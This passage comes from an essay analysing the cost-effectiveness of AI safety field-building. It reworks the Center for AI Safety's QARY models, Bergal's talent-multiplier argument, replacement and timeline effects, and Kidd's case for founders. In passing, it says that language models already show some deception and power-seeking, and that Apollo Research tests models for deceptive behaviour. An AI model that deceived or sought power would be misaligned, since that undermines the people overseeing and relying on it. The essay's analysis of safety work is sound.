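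Among the student programs, only the stipends beat both baselines, funding a PhD student and funding a scientist. The student group does four times as well as the first but slightly worse than the second. CAIS's own course scores below both, which suggests that the modellers were not trying to make the center look good, but the professional programs, which score best, were also part of CAIS's portfolio.

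The Atlas result is the least reliable of the four student results. The organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modellers guessed them and leaned towards optimism where they were very unsure. They used past costs, although Atlas was about to cut its stipends.

The estimate for the stipends changes greatly at each step of the calculation. Under the invented program's assumptions, $50,000 pays for about 24 students, who add 28 QARYs. Using estimates of these students' actual career prospects raises that to 130, and weighting for ability and relevance raises it to 900. Nearly all of the second increase comes from relevance, since the modellers give these students roughly average ability. Accounting for lower early-career productivity, departures from AI and the time discount then cuts the total to 17.

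### The NeurIPS social from inputs to result

The social's inputs are easier to recover because its guests were already researchers and the modellers assumed that all of them had average ability. The table reconstructs the calculation from the modellers' published results for each step and from figures a reader found in their code.

| Input | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 300 | 300 |
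| Scientist-equivalents per attendee | 2.2 | 660 |
| Ability | 1 | 660 |
| Increase in relevance | 0.051 | 34 |
| Years of research after discounting and other adjustments | 4.3 | 145 |

The published total is 150, and rounding accounts for the difference. Dividing 150 by the cost of $0.0052 million gives 29,000.

The average attendee counts as 2.2 scientists because each professor counts as ten. The increase in relevance is small, from 0.206 to 0.257 on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1, but the modellers assume it lasts for the rest of each attendee's career. If the increase wore off after a year, the social would add about 31 QARYs, or 5,900 per $1 million.

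The reader who went through the code traced the increase to what looked like an assumption that 103 people each gained 0.2 in relevance, averaged over 400 attendees. The reader was surprised that one event would lastingly change what about a quarter of the guests work on. The reader also noticed that the number of attendees elsewhere in the code averages about 312. Dividing by 312 instead of 400 would raise the gain to 0.066, so this apparent mismatch makes the social look slightly worse than it should.

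The cost leaves out attendees' time. If 300 researchers each spent an hour there and their time is worth $150 an hour, the event used $45,000 of time on a budget of $5,200. Including that time would cut the result to about 3,000 QARYs per $1 million, which is still 18 times the scientist baseline. The $45,000 overstates the cost of their time, because some attendees would have spent the hour at another social.

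The result is also weak evidence of what a larger grant could achieve, since spending $1 million on socials at one conference would not produce 29,000 QARYs. The modellers did not conclude that CAIS should drop its prizes and workshops, but they did find that a smaller workshop would be better value. Cutting $75,000 of awards from the workshop's $110,000 budget would reduce the benefit from 360 to 250 QARYs. Those awards add 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, compared with about 7,000 per $1 million for the rest of the budget.

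### Which inputs move the ranking

These programs differ far more in cost per participant than in anything else. The modellers first assign the same benefit to every participant in a set of programs, so dividing the total benefit at that step by the benefit per person gives the approximate number of participants, which the next table uses.

| Program | Cost per participant | QARYs per participant |
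|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $80,000 | 0.38 |
| MLSS | $6,000 | 0.12 |
| Student group | $2,300 | 0.32 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $2,100 | 0.70 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $325 | 0.13 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $190 | 0.64 |
| NeurIPS social | $17 | 0.50 |

The benefit per participant varies by a factor of six, and the cost per participant by a factor of nearly 5,000. The final ranking of all seven programs matches the order of their cost per participant. By these estimates, a few minutes or hours at a social add more research per person than ten days and a scholarship for a talented teenager. The models give this result because many conference guests are senior and already doing research, while most of the teenagers will never become researchers and the rest will take years to do so.

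Cost is also one of the few inputs that anyone can check. The benefits depend mainly on relevance, which is CAIS's judgment of how useful different topics are. In CAIS's example, a student with a 10% chance of moving from an irrelevant topic to one with a relevance weight of 100 has the same value as a student with a 1% chance of moving to one with a weight of 1,000. CAIS says that two plausible views of relevance could lead to results a thousandfold apart.

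A hypothetical competition that resembles the Trojan Detection Challenge, but costs $15,000 less and concerns power aversion (getting AI systems not to seek power), scores 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, against 390 for the original. The modellers weight power aversion at 100 and trojans at 10. Someone who thinks the topics are equally useful would see little difference between the two competitions.

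The modellers also varied less contentious inputs and called the student results surprisingly stable. They changed the gap between scientists and other roles by a factor of about 3.2, fixed costs by the same factor, and graduates' job prospects by a factor of about 1.3. Only changing the gap between roles altered any student program's cost-effectiveness by a factor of three or more, and only for the student group, which includes current PhD students. These input changes are small compared with the range of views on relevance, so the test is reassuring only to someone who already shares CAIS's priorities.

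### Research now or research later

The time discount matters most in comparisons between students and people who already do research. Before the modellers adjust for productivity, departures and timing, the undergraduate stipends score 18,000 QARYs per $1 million and the Trojan Detection Challenge scores 5,500. After the adjustments, the stipends score 340 and the challenge scores 390.

The next table gives the value of a career that ends 60 years from now, in years of research done today. It leaves out changes in productivity and the chance of leaving the field. Eight years is roughly how long a third-year undergraduate needs to finish a PhD.

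| Annual discount | Starts now | Starts in 2 years | Starts in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 58 | 52 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.16 |

If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, a researcher who can start now is worth six who will start in eight years. At 30%, which the modellers also find plausible, that researcher is worth more than 17.

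The Center for AI Safety justifies the discount by how research fields grow. New fields in machine learning often expand exponentially at first, so early work faces less competition and has more influence on what follows. The Center suggests that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, had begun a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. Shorter AI timelines would also favour a high discount.

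The modellers acknowledge the opposing view that the most valuable safety work will need more advanced models and better concepts than researchers have today. Someone who holds this view might even prefer later research, which would make the discount negative. The modellers reply that studying current systems is useful because language models already show some deception and power-seeking, and that tests and benchmarks should remain useful even if the design of AI systems changes.

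Among the student programs, the discount rate mainly affects the student group, because its PhD students start contributing soonest. The group ranks first of the four at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones.

### Objections and replies

Several commenters wanted to know where the inputs came from. The modellers had asked people who ran the programs what participants worked on beforehand and how the program might have changed that. They then adjusted the answers for consistency and for differences with the views of CAIS staff. They wrote that most inputs followed "a short moment of thought". In the professional analysis, they say this is not a robust way to estimate something as important as relevance, and that future evaluators should compare participants' research records before and after a program with those of a control group.

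A LessWrong reader asked how the modellers had estimated the number of researchers whom the social and the workshop persuaded to change topic. The modellers explained the interviews and added that these estimates have little effect on how the professional programs compare. They said the assumed effect on relevance differs between programs by a factor of about two, while cost per participant differs by a factor of about 20 and average scientist-equivalence by a factor of about seven. The reader replied that a method for turning intuitions into decisions may help the people who have the intuitions, but is not obviously useful to anyone else.

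The reply's arithmetic is right, but the twofold difference in effects is only the interviewees' guess. If the workshop changed many people's research and the social changed nobody's, the social would be worth nothing, however little it cost. The comparison with the baselines is more robust, because the social would still match the scientist baseline if the modellers had overstated its benefit by a factor of 170.

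Another reader questioned the baselines, asking how paying one scientist for a year could produce more than 80 years of research. The modellers assume that the scientist has ten times average ability and moves from an irrelevant topic to trojans, which have a weight of 10. Oliver Zhang, who advised on the project and comments as oliver z, confirmed that these two factors of ten multiply to about 100. Discounting over the year reduces this to just under 90, and productivity slightly below its peak reduces it further to 84.

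A PhD student has the same multiplier of 100 but counts as only a tenth of a scientist. The modellers roughly calculated the total as 100 × 0.1 × 5 years × 0.5 for productivity × 0.5 for the discount = 12.5. They said that correcting the rounded inputs gives 8.4, close to the 8.7 in their results. But a 20% discount over five years averages 0.6, which would raise the total to 15. To get 8.7, productivity must average about 0.3, which is plausible if students produce little in their first years.

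Another reader could not find the tenfold ability in the published code. Every ability setting was 1, and so was the average ability when the reader ran the models. The reader asked about this in the thread, which ends without an answer. The published total of 84 clearly includes a factor of about 100, so the modellers may have entered the ability difference somewhere else, for example in relevance.

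The answer matters because the baselines determine which programs look worth funding. If the baselines assumed average ability, the scientist baseline would fall from 170 to 17 QARYs per $1 million and the PhD baseline from 35 to 3.5. The student group would then produce eight times as many QARYs per dollar as funding a scientist, instead of slightly fewer. MLSS would roughly match the scientist baseline instead of falling far below it, and even Atlas would beat the PhD baseline.

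It is fair to assume tenfold ability if a funder can identify such people and hire them for $500,000 a year. But the modellers give most program participants an ability of about 1, so the comparison favors the baselines by setting exceptional researchers against ordinary ones. In another respect it favors the programs, because the modellers credit them with effects that last for decades, while the baselines' benefits stop when the funding stops.

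### Holton's conversion for AI Safety Camp

In January 2024, a commenter on the assessment by Holton and Yagudin asked how AI Safety Camp would score in these models. Holton used a cost of $30,000 per new researcher, the top of his headline range, and assumed each one does ten years of quality-adjusted, time-discounted research. Ten QARYs for $30,000 is 333 per $1 million.

He thought this was similar to the models' result for MLSS, but MLSS scores only 19. The figure is close to the result for the undergraduate stipends, which is 340. The camp would match MLSS only if each new researcher it produced added less than 0.6 QARYs over a whole career.

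The match with the stipends depends entirely on the ten-year figure, which Holton chose for illustration and did not derive from the careers of camp alumni. Five years would give 167, close to the scientist baseline, and one year would give 33, close to the PhD baseline.

Another commenter, Joel Becker, thought 333 was far too high. He pointed out that Holton had given people who become engineers the same weight as scientists, though the modellers value an engineer at a tenth of a scientist. He also argued that ten discounted years was implausible, because at a 20% annual discount rate even an endless career is worth only five years of research done today. Holton accepted both points. He replaced the ten years with 4.5, assumed that half of the new researchers become scientists and ignored the rest, and got about 75. He added that a three-year delay before people enter the field would halve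 that figure.

| Assumptions | At $12,000 per researcher | At $30,000 per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ten discounted years | 833 | 333 |
| Ten calendar years at a 20% discount | 375 | 150 |
| Only half become scientists | 188 | 75 |
| Three-year delay | 94 | 38 |

*QARYs per $1 million. The $12,000 column applies Holton's steps to the bottom of his headline range.*

The corrected figures are still not comparable with the models' results, because Holton didn't weight them for relevance. Becker's limit of five years holds only for someone of average ability working on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness. If the camp's alumni work on topics as relevant as trojans, the camp's score rises from 75 to 750, more than four times the scientist baseline. Holton's correction also leaves out professors. If one new researcher in twenty became a professor, the camp's score would roughly double.

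### Use since 2023

It is unclear whether CAIS still uses the models or has updated them. A commenter on the student analysis asked whether CAIS had changed its programs because of the results or still relied on the approach, but no one in the thread answered. The commenter also asked which inputs came from participant surveys and which were the center's own views.

In April 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism linked to the student analysis in an advertisement for a co-founder to spin off its support for AI safety groups, the kind of program that had scored 140. The code is public, so anyone can substitute their own costs, discount rate or views on relevance. Some inputs were out of date from the start, because CAIS had already replaced MLSS with a newer course, Intro to ML Safety, which the modellers expected to be more cost-effective but did not score.

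## Coefficient Giving's argument that recruiting others multiplies a career

The Center for AI Safety's models estimate how much research a funder gets for its money, but someone choosing between doing research and running a fellowship needs to know which would lead to more direct work in total. Bergal (2026) argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that running the fellowship often would. She is writing about people whom organisations such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams are only just willing to hire. She thinks many of them could found a field-building organisation, or join one early, and would have more impact that way.

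### The argument and its two premises

In the simplest version of the argument, a person can spend a little time either on direct work or on persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. Bergal says that persuading the friend is probably better, because it almost doubles the person's lifetime impact.

Suppose both friends have 40 working years ahead and one spends a year persuading the other. Together they do 79 years of direct work, 1.98 times the 40 years the recruiter would have done alone. The talent multiplier is 40, because the field gains 40 years of work for the one year given up. The figures differ because the first compares whole careers, while the multiplier compares a year of recruiting with a year of direct work.

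Bergal names two premises, one about how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and the other about how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. Nearly all of her evidence concerns the second. She argues that simple programs reliably change what people work on, so careers are not too accidental to steer. For the first premise, she offers her own intuitions and those of people she knows. She writes that she has no rigorous method for comparing direct work with capacity-building and that several views are plausible.

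Her intuitions come partly from her own job. When she joined the funder in 2021, she split her time equally between technical safety grants and capacity-building grants. She later moved to capacity-building full time, partly because she thought that team was several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She now thinks technical grantmaking has much better opportunities than it had in 2021, though she still considers capacity-building "massively underrated".

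Her judgment about 2021 compares two ways of giving away money. A grantmaker who changes teams still has a budget and does much the same work. A researcher who starts a fellowship gives up research for a job they may not be good at, so a severalfold difference between the two teams doesn't imply the same difference for the researcher.

Bergal also quotes four people from outside her team, two at Coefficient Giving and two at Redwood. All four are positive about capacity-building, but they don't all endorse her claim about hiring. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, did not know how many of the people she has in mind could found an organisation, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. He described Redwood and MATS as two philosophies for getting more safety research done. He said it was very unclear which had worked better, and that MATS was at least competitive.

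Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, put more weight on researchers doing some field-building alongside their research. This requires giving up much less than changing jobs does, and it can have a large effect. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood, told Bergal that he probably wouldn't have gotten the job without a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub at a student retreat. If a researcher has 100 two-hour conversations and one of them brings someone into the field a year early, 200 hours of talking add about 2,000 hours of work, a multiplier of ten. But nobody records the conversations that lead nowhere, so the success rate could be far lower than one in 100.

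### The haste consideration

The argument is older than most AI safety organisations and comes from effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible. In *The haste consideration*, an essay for 80,000 Hours, Wage (2012) argued that resources for improving the world are worth far more if people have them sooner. Someone who persuades one other person to become an equally committed altruist within two years may do more good in those two years than in a lifetime of direct work.

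This amounts to an annual rate of return on recruiting, as Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* points out:

(1 + r)^N = 2

If it takes someone two years to recruit another person like themselves, the rate of return is 41% a year. If every recruit went on to recruit at the same pace, one person would become about a million in 40 years, and starting two years earlier would double the final number. Reducing Suffering rejects this as too optimistic.

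The criticism turned out to be right. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's essay, reports that effective altruism was growing by more than 50% a year around 2010 but by only about 10% a year in 2018–2020. Growth slows once a movement has reached most of the people open to its ideas. In that case, recruiting people earlier only brings the movement to its full size sooner.

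AI safety has been growing about as fast as effective altruism once did. 80,000 Hours puts the field's growth at 3,000% over the eight years to 2025, or a little over 50% a year. If AI safety also levels off, recruiting someone today will mostly help the field reach its eventual size sooner. That is less valuable than a permanent increase in its size if the field has decades to work, but may be nearly as good if the most important work has to happen within a few years.

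Bergal's argument doesn't depend on compounding growth, because the recruits in it do direct work. Hazell (2025), in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, is closer to Wage's version. He uses "multiplier effect" to mean a feedback loop in which people who benefit from a fellowship later train others, and some of them run programs.

There is some evidence that this loop is weak. The student organisers in Kairos's Pathfinder program seem the most likely future field-builders, but 80,000 Hours reports that most have gone on to pursue research. Suppose each field-builder recruits three people, and one recruit in ten becomes a field-builder who does the same. The first field-builder eventually adds 3.9 people to direct work, compared with three if no recruits became field-builders. Even that gain requires several rounds of recruiting, which might take a decade or more.

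### What the surveys found

Most of the evidence that recruiting works comes from two surveys that the funder's capacity-building team ran in 2020 and 2023. Each covered a few hundred people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, important work on global catastrophic risks.

Eli Rose ran the first survey and says in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it was published only to inform others. The team invited mostly people whom it or its advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. It also favoured people whose careers had changed fairly recently, Rose explains, because it wanted to know which programs were working at the time. The survey had about a tenth as many respondents as that year's EA Survey, a broader survey of effective altruists, but it asked each of them for far more information, including their life story. Open Philanthropy asked in several ways what had mattered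 on people's way into the work, and these produced different measures of a program's influence.

In 2023, 329 people listed the four things that had most influenced their current career path. They had no list to choose from, and their answers included partners and curiosity. About 197 of them (60%) named at least one program or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
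|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 5 | 2% |

The figures for MATS and the online course are low mostly because both were new at the time. Bergal says the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022 and that readers shouldn't treat it as current. She also warns that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations. People whom a university group suggested for the survey are more likely than average to credit a university group. The funder's name on the survey may also have reminded people of programs it pays for.

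Even with these problems, the results are good evidence that field-building influences careers. If programs made no difference, it would be odd for so many people to name them unprompted. They could also have named books, friends or news about AI, and many did.

But the survey lacks information needed to calculate a multiplier, because the team asked only people who were already in the field or close to it. Nobody knows how much time field-builders spent on those people, or on people who attended the same events and then did something else.

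The missing figure for organisers' time could determine whether the multiplier is above or below one. Suppose a quarter of the 82 people who named a university group would not have entered the field without it. If each works for four years and is half as productive as the organisers would have been, together they add the equivalent of 41 years of an organiser's direct work. The multiplier is then 4.1 if organisers gave up ten years of direct work to run the groups, and 0.2 if they gave up 200.

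Respondents may also name an influence that wasn't necessary. If every student at a university who worries about AI joins the local group, all of them may later name it, including those who would have found the field by reading. The 60% figure is weaker still as evidence for the funder's own grants. The funder's team pays for a large share of all field-building, so many respondents were bound to name something it funds, and some of those programs could have found other donors.

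The personal histories Bergal collected are more helpful on this point, though she chose them herself and says they aren't representative. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, thought that being around people at Oxford who already cared about AI safety might have sped her up by six months. Gabriel Wu, at OpenAI, said that Harvard's student group kept pushing him to apply for things, which made him much more likely to attend a training bootcamp.

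Neel Nanda's history shows how hard it is to divide the credit. He expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. He lists a piece of fan fiction, a summer program, Cambridge's effective altruism group, a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships as important influences on his choice. 80,000 Hours introduced him to some people he already knew but hadn't thought to contact. Each influence may have been necessary, or several may have been enough without the rest. Since he has since mentored about 60 fellows, a small increase in his probability of entering the field could be worth more than several ordinary recruits.

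### Calculating a multiplier

For a field-builder who recruits people into direct work, the talent multiplier is:

(recruits × counterfactual share × relative productivity × years worked × share of roles not otherwise filled) / years of direct work the field-builder gave up

Relative productivity compares the recruit's productivity with the field-builder's. In Bergal's example of the two friends, it is 1 because they are equally talented. The counterfactual share is also 1 because the friend would not have entered the field otherwise, and the share of roles not otherwise filled is 1 because nobody else would have done the work.

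In a less favourable example with invented inputs, a researcher spends two years running a program, and six participants enter the field, three of whom would not have done so otherwise. Each of those three is half as productive as the researcher and works for four years.

| Assumptions | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Every role would otherwise have stayed empty | 3 × 0.5 × 4 / 2 | 3 |
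| Half of the roles would have been filled anyway | 3 × 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 / 2 | 1.5 |
| Half filled anyway, and only two working years remain | 3 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 / 2 | 0.75 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, the researcher would have contributed more by staying in research. The program and its participants are the same in all three rows. The multiplier falls from 3 to 0.75 because of job market conditions and a forecast about AI.

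80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot Impact. It says that BlueDot has reached over 7,000 people and that almost 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot's team of seven is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. From this, 80,000 Hours concludes that each team member has probably contributed more than they would have in direct work.

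BlueDot has existed since 2021, so a staff of seven would have given up 35 years of direct work over five years. The real figure is probably lower because the team would have been smaller at first. If the 100 recruits are half as productive as the staff and work for four years each, and half of their roles would otherwise have stayed empty, they add 100 years of direct work, for a multiplier of 2.9 (100 divided by 35). The multiplier stays above 1 as long as the courses are responsible for at least 3.5% of the careers.

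The 10% is an assumption, and the count of 1,000 alumni is puzzling because it is nearly as large as the whole field was in 2025. BlueDot's alumni would make up most of the field unless the field has grown very fast since then or BlueDot defines an AI safety role more broadly. If only 300 of the alumni have jobs that would count toward the field estimate, the multiplier falls to 0.9. The calculation also leaves out the time of discussion group leaders who aren't on BlueDot's staff.

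Individual field-builders' results will vary more than these averages suggest. Three recruits who average half the field-builder's productivity could be three ordinary researchers, or one excellent researcher and two people who contribute almost nothing. Someone who runs a small program for two years may achieve very little or a great deal, depending on whether the program recruits one exceptional person.

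The two years can also take away more than two years of research. 80,000 Hours says that people generally find it easier to move from direct work to field-building than back. A researcher who needs an extra year to return to their old level loses three years, which lowers a multiplier of 3 to 2. One commenter on Bergal's essay suggested that funders insure people against this risk by promising $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if their project fails and they can't find a decent job. The commenter expected such payments to be rare, because most people good enough to get the offer would soon find work.

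### Whether someone else would have filled the role

Surveys of recruits can provide some evidence on whether they would have entered the field anyway. Employers can better judge whether someone else would have filled a recruit's role, because they know who else applied.

Replacement is probably most common in junior research, where programs are training so many fellows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026, though some may attend more than one program.

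If the fellows are 1,500 different people and 80% of them want to stay in the field, there are 1,200 candidates. If the field had about 1,100 people in 2025 and grows by half, as it has in an average year, it will have 550 new jobs, some of them outside research. On these assumptions there are more than two candidates for every new job, so an additional junior researcher of average ability would mostly change who gets hired.

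Żurek reports that around 80% of former fellows appear to work in AI safety, an estimate based mainly on evidence from MATS. She doubts the share is higher across all programs and sees several reasons it could be lower. If 80% of such large cohorts found jobs, the field would have to double in a year.

Outside junior research, employers report too few qualified candidates. According to 80,000 Hours, the policy institute IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised a job helping to run the programme. Żurek finds that operations roles are among the hardest to fill, especially senior ones such as head of operations. Employers want experienced people who are committed to AI safety, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people without that commitment. An empty senior post can also stop an organisation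 from hiring several researchers.

The multiplier in the example therefore depends on which roles the three recruits fill. It is 0.75 if they go into junior research and only a quarter of their roles would otherwise have stayed empty, but 2.7 if they go into senior operations and nine in ten would have. Most programs train researchers, so the average recruit is probably closer to the first case.

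Żurek acknowledges that she had been involved in AI safety for four months, that her review relies heavily on what MATS and Coefficient Giving have published, and that she found no solid data on whether the field has too few leaders or founders. Commenters disputed her claim that almost nobody outside AI safety and effective altruism has field-building experience. One pointed to the environmental movement, where the Sierra Club alone has chapters in every US state. If employers have not looked there, the shortage could shrink without new training programs.

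A vacancy doesn't prove that good candidates are missing. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters in it. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. A hiring manager said that at least 20 applicants in each round looked ready to advance immediately, yet interviewees described positions that stayed empty for months. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire.

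Employers are this cautious partly because one organisation found that people with impressive operational careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, and because technical teams have too few senior staff to supervise anyone who needs help. But if employers leave posts empty because they distrust what they can learn from an application, another qualified applicant may not fill the post. A mentor's reference or a faster hiring process might then do more good than another applicant.

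Replacement also affects the direct work the field-builder gives up. Bergal is addressing people at the margin of being hired, who she says are competing for jobs at well-known organisations. If one of them leaves to run a fellowship, the next candidate does most of the work they would have done. Suppose the next candidate does only half of it. The two years given up then become one, and the 1.5 in the second row of the example goes back up to 3.

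This is probably the best argument for her claim about hiring, though she doesn't make it in these terms. A surplus of junior researchers makes recruiting another one less valuable, but it also means that less research is lost when a researcher leaves to do field-building. A replaceable researcher has the most to gain from switching if they would be hard to replace as a field-builder, particularly if they would recruit people for roles that employers can't fill. An outstanding researcher with a unique research agenda has the least to gain if they would run another course for juniors.

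The formula leaves out what recruits would have done outside AI safety. One commenter on Bergal's essay asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should change fields, and said they had met dozens of people who felt pressure to work on AI whatever their skills. Another replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk. If a recruit's old job was half as valuable as the new one, the move adds only half the value counted in the multiplier. This correction matters less the more important one thinks AI safety is relative to other causes.

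### How much time is left

In the third row of the example, recruits have only two working years left. That could happen because they leave the field early, but the more common worry is that AI systems will soon do the work better than they can.

One commenter on Bergal's essay thought perhaps half the people who start working on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with frontier AI systems in research ability. The commenter expected AI to surpass top human experts around 2028 and already favored giving less priority to introductory programs. If half the recruits in the worked example can't add anything to what AI systems do, the multiplier halves.

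Others replied that people in AI safety have most of their impact by helping others understand the risks, not by doing research, and that newcomers can be useful without five years' experience, especially with AI models to help them. The first commenter accepted that the argument applies much less to policy and communications, but expected that AI agents would soon replace people with little knowledge of AI safety even in managing other agents.

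Employers' expectations support part of this objection. Most of the technical organisations MATS Research interviewed expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. They still mainly wanted people who can carry out experiments quickly, which is what fellowships are good at producing. A program started today to train people for current jobs could be preparing them for jobs that will soon be scarce.

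Bergal also addressed whether short timelines favour direct work. She said they count somewhat against programs for much younger people, such as high school students. But she had often seen people, including some university students, become useful within a year of getting involved, so most capacity-building still looked very good to her even on very short timelines.

Her reply addresses how long people take to start, but the multiplier also depends on how long they can work afterward. The next table uses the earlier example of three counterfactual recruits, who are half as productive and half of whose roles would have been filled anyway. The field-builder spends two years on the program and recruits people, on average, one year in. Their work stops counting when AI takes over.

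| Years until AI takes over the work | Recruits start after six months | Recruits start after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

With five years left, the program beats direct work only if recruits become useful quickly. With three years left, the field-builder would do better in direct work even if every recruit became useful within six months. To reach a multiplier of 1 on that timeline, they would need more than five counterfactual recruits instead of three, or recruits nearly as productive as themselves.

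Bergal's view that even very short timelines favour most capacity-building therefore holds only if each year of effort produces more or better recruits than this example assumes. The best programs may well achieve this, but a new organisation is less likely to, because it can spend much of its first year hiring staff and finding participants.

Valuing early work more highly also lowers the multiplier, because the field-builder gives up research now and the recruits do theirs later. At the 20% annual discount in the Center for AI Safety's models, a multiplier of 3 falls to about 1.6 if the recruits do their four years of work after the two-year program ends. If half of the roles would have been filled anyway, it falls to 0.8.

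An expected increase in funding, however, strengthens the case for recruiting. Another commenter on Bergal's essay predicted that donations from people who made money at Anthropic would soon leave the field short of people and good projects to fund. More money would create more jobs, which would make each recruit less replaceable. The commenter thought that field-builders should start immediately because programs take time to set up. If the money arrives in two years and AI takes over the work in five, people recruited now would be ready when the new jobs open and would have three years to work in them.

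Experienced professionals need less training than students, so they could in principle contribute sooner. Bergal would like to see more programs for mid-career professionals, particularly in the San Francisco Bay Area. However, one senior professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A process that long would take up a third of the remaining time for someone with two useful years left.

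## Ryan Kidd's claim that founders and field-builders multiply talent

Bergal's essay is about people who run programs. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS extends the argument to founders of all kinds, including those who start research organisations. He argues that founders and field-builders recruit, train and find work for others, so the field needs them more than it needs further individual hires. If AI safety is to grow 10 to 100 times in eight years, he writes, "we need multiplicative capacity, not just marginal hires". He discloses that he is a founder and field-builder, and admits that much of the post lacks the evidence he would like.

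Kidd argues in part that people who could start organisations do research instead because researchers tend to get more prestige, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers. Shlegeris of Redwood agreed in the discussion that the field undervalues work that multiplies the work of others, and said this makes it harder for MATS to hire. The problem may have eased since then. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* advertises a founding and field-building track for winter 2027, and Coefficient Giving has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders.

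### Applications grow faster than the field

According to Kidd, mentor applications to MATS are growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, but "deployed research talent" is growing only 1.25-fold. A field growing 1.25-fold a year would be six times as large after eight years. To grow tenfold in the same period, it would need to grow 1.33-fold a year, and to grow a hundredfold, 1.78-fold, which is about how fast fellow applications are already growing.

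Kidd doesn't define deployed research talent or make clear whether it covers only MATS alumni or the whole field. If he means the whole field, his rate is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' estimate, which implies the field grew about thirtyfold in the eight years to 2025.

The gap suggests that interest is growing faster than the field's capacity to use it. MATS's acceptance rate for fellows fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. A lack of willing mentors probably isn't the reason, since MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. It may have too few good mentors, or too little money, staff or office space. If the limit is the size of MATS, a founder could start a second program with some of the mentors it rejects, which would support Kidd's case. But a founder also needs funding, and in another comment Kidd lists grantmakers alongside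 founders and field-builders as a constraint on growth.

### Compounding

Growth compounds, as in the feedback loop Hazell describes, only if enough of a program's trainees become mentors to make each cohort larger than the last.

Suppose a field has 100 mentors who each train three people a year. If one in ten of those people becomes a mentor the following year, the number of mentors grows by 30% a year. That is close to the rate Kidd would need for tenfold growth. The table compares this case with three others.

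| Assumption | People entering the field in year 8 | Total over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten becomes a mentor after one year | 1,880 | 7,160 |
| One in ten becomes a mentor after three years | 830 | 3,860 |
| One in ten becomes a mentor after one year, but the field has only 500 new jobs a year | 500 | 3,690 |
| Nobody becomes a mentor | 300 | 2,400 |

*Hypothetical figures. In the third row, only people who find jobs can become mentors.*

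Making people wait two more years before they can mentor removes almost half of the total, and limiting jobs has a similar effect. In the third row, the programs train about 1,260 people in year 8, but more than 750 of them find no job in the field, so spending more on training at that point would not add anyone to it.

At least one MATS mentor developed quickly. Nanda, now one of its most prolific mentors, had published relatively few papers when Kidd first approached him and, as far as Kidd knew, had little experience of mentoring or field-building. But one exceptional mentor is little evidence of how often ordinary fellows become mentors, and neither Kidd nor MATS gives that rate.

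Unlike people who run courses, founders can create jobs. One commenter on Kidd's post pointed out that a new hire may only take a job the next candidate would have filled, whereas a founder may create an organisation and jobs that would not otherwise exist. If jobs are scarce, a founder who creates ten could add more to the field than a program that trains another hundred people.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, disagreed that growth depends on founders. He said that anyone who only wants a larger field should join a big employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind and help it recruit, since these companies can hire many people, though he thought this would probably be bad for the world in many cases. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more for the field's growth by starting a research organisation or training program. Neither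 offered figures. Large companies have the money to create jobs, so the disagreement is mostly about whether safety work there is as valuable as work elsewhere.

### Apollo Research and the effect of one success

Kidd says about 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, which would be roughly 45 people by the end of 2025. He doesn't claim credit for all of them. He says he encouraged them only with a short talk in each program and an invitation to come and chat, and he expects that most were already interested in founding something.

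Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is the clearest success. Marius Hobbhahn started it in 2023 after attending MATS, and it now has about 40 people. He told Bergal that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed his research agenda and found some of its first staff.

An organisation of that size can account for most of what a program achieves. Suppose 30 of a program's 100 participants enter the field because of it and stay for four years, and another participant founds an organisation that employs 40 people for four years.

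| What the program gets credit for | Years of work added | Years per participant |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 new researchers only | 120 | 1.2 |
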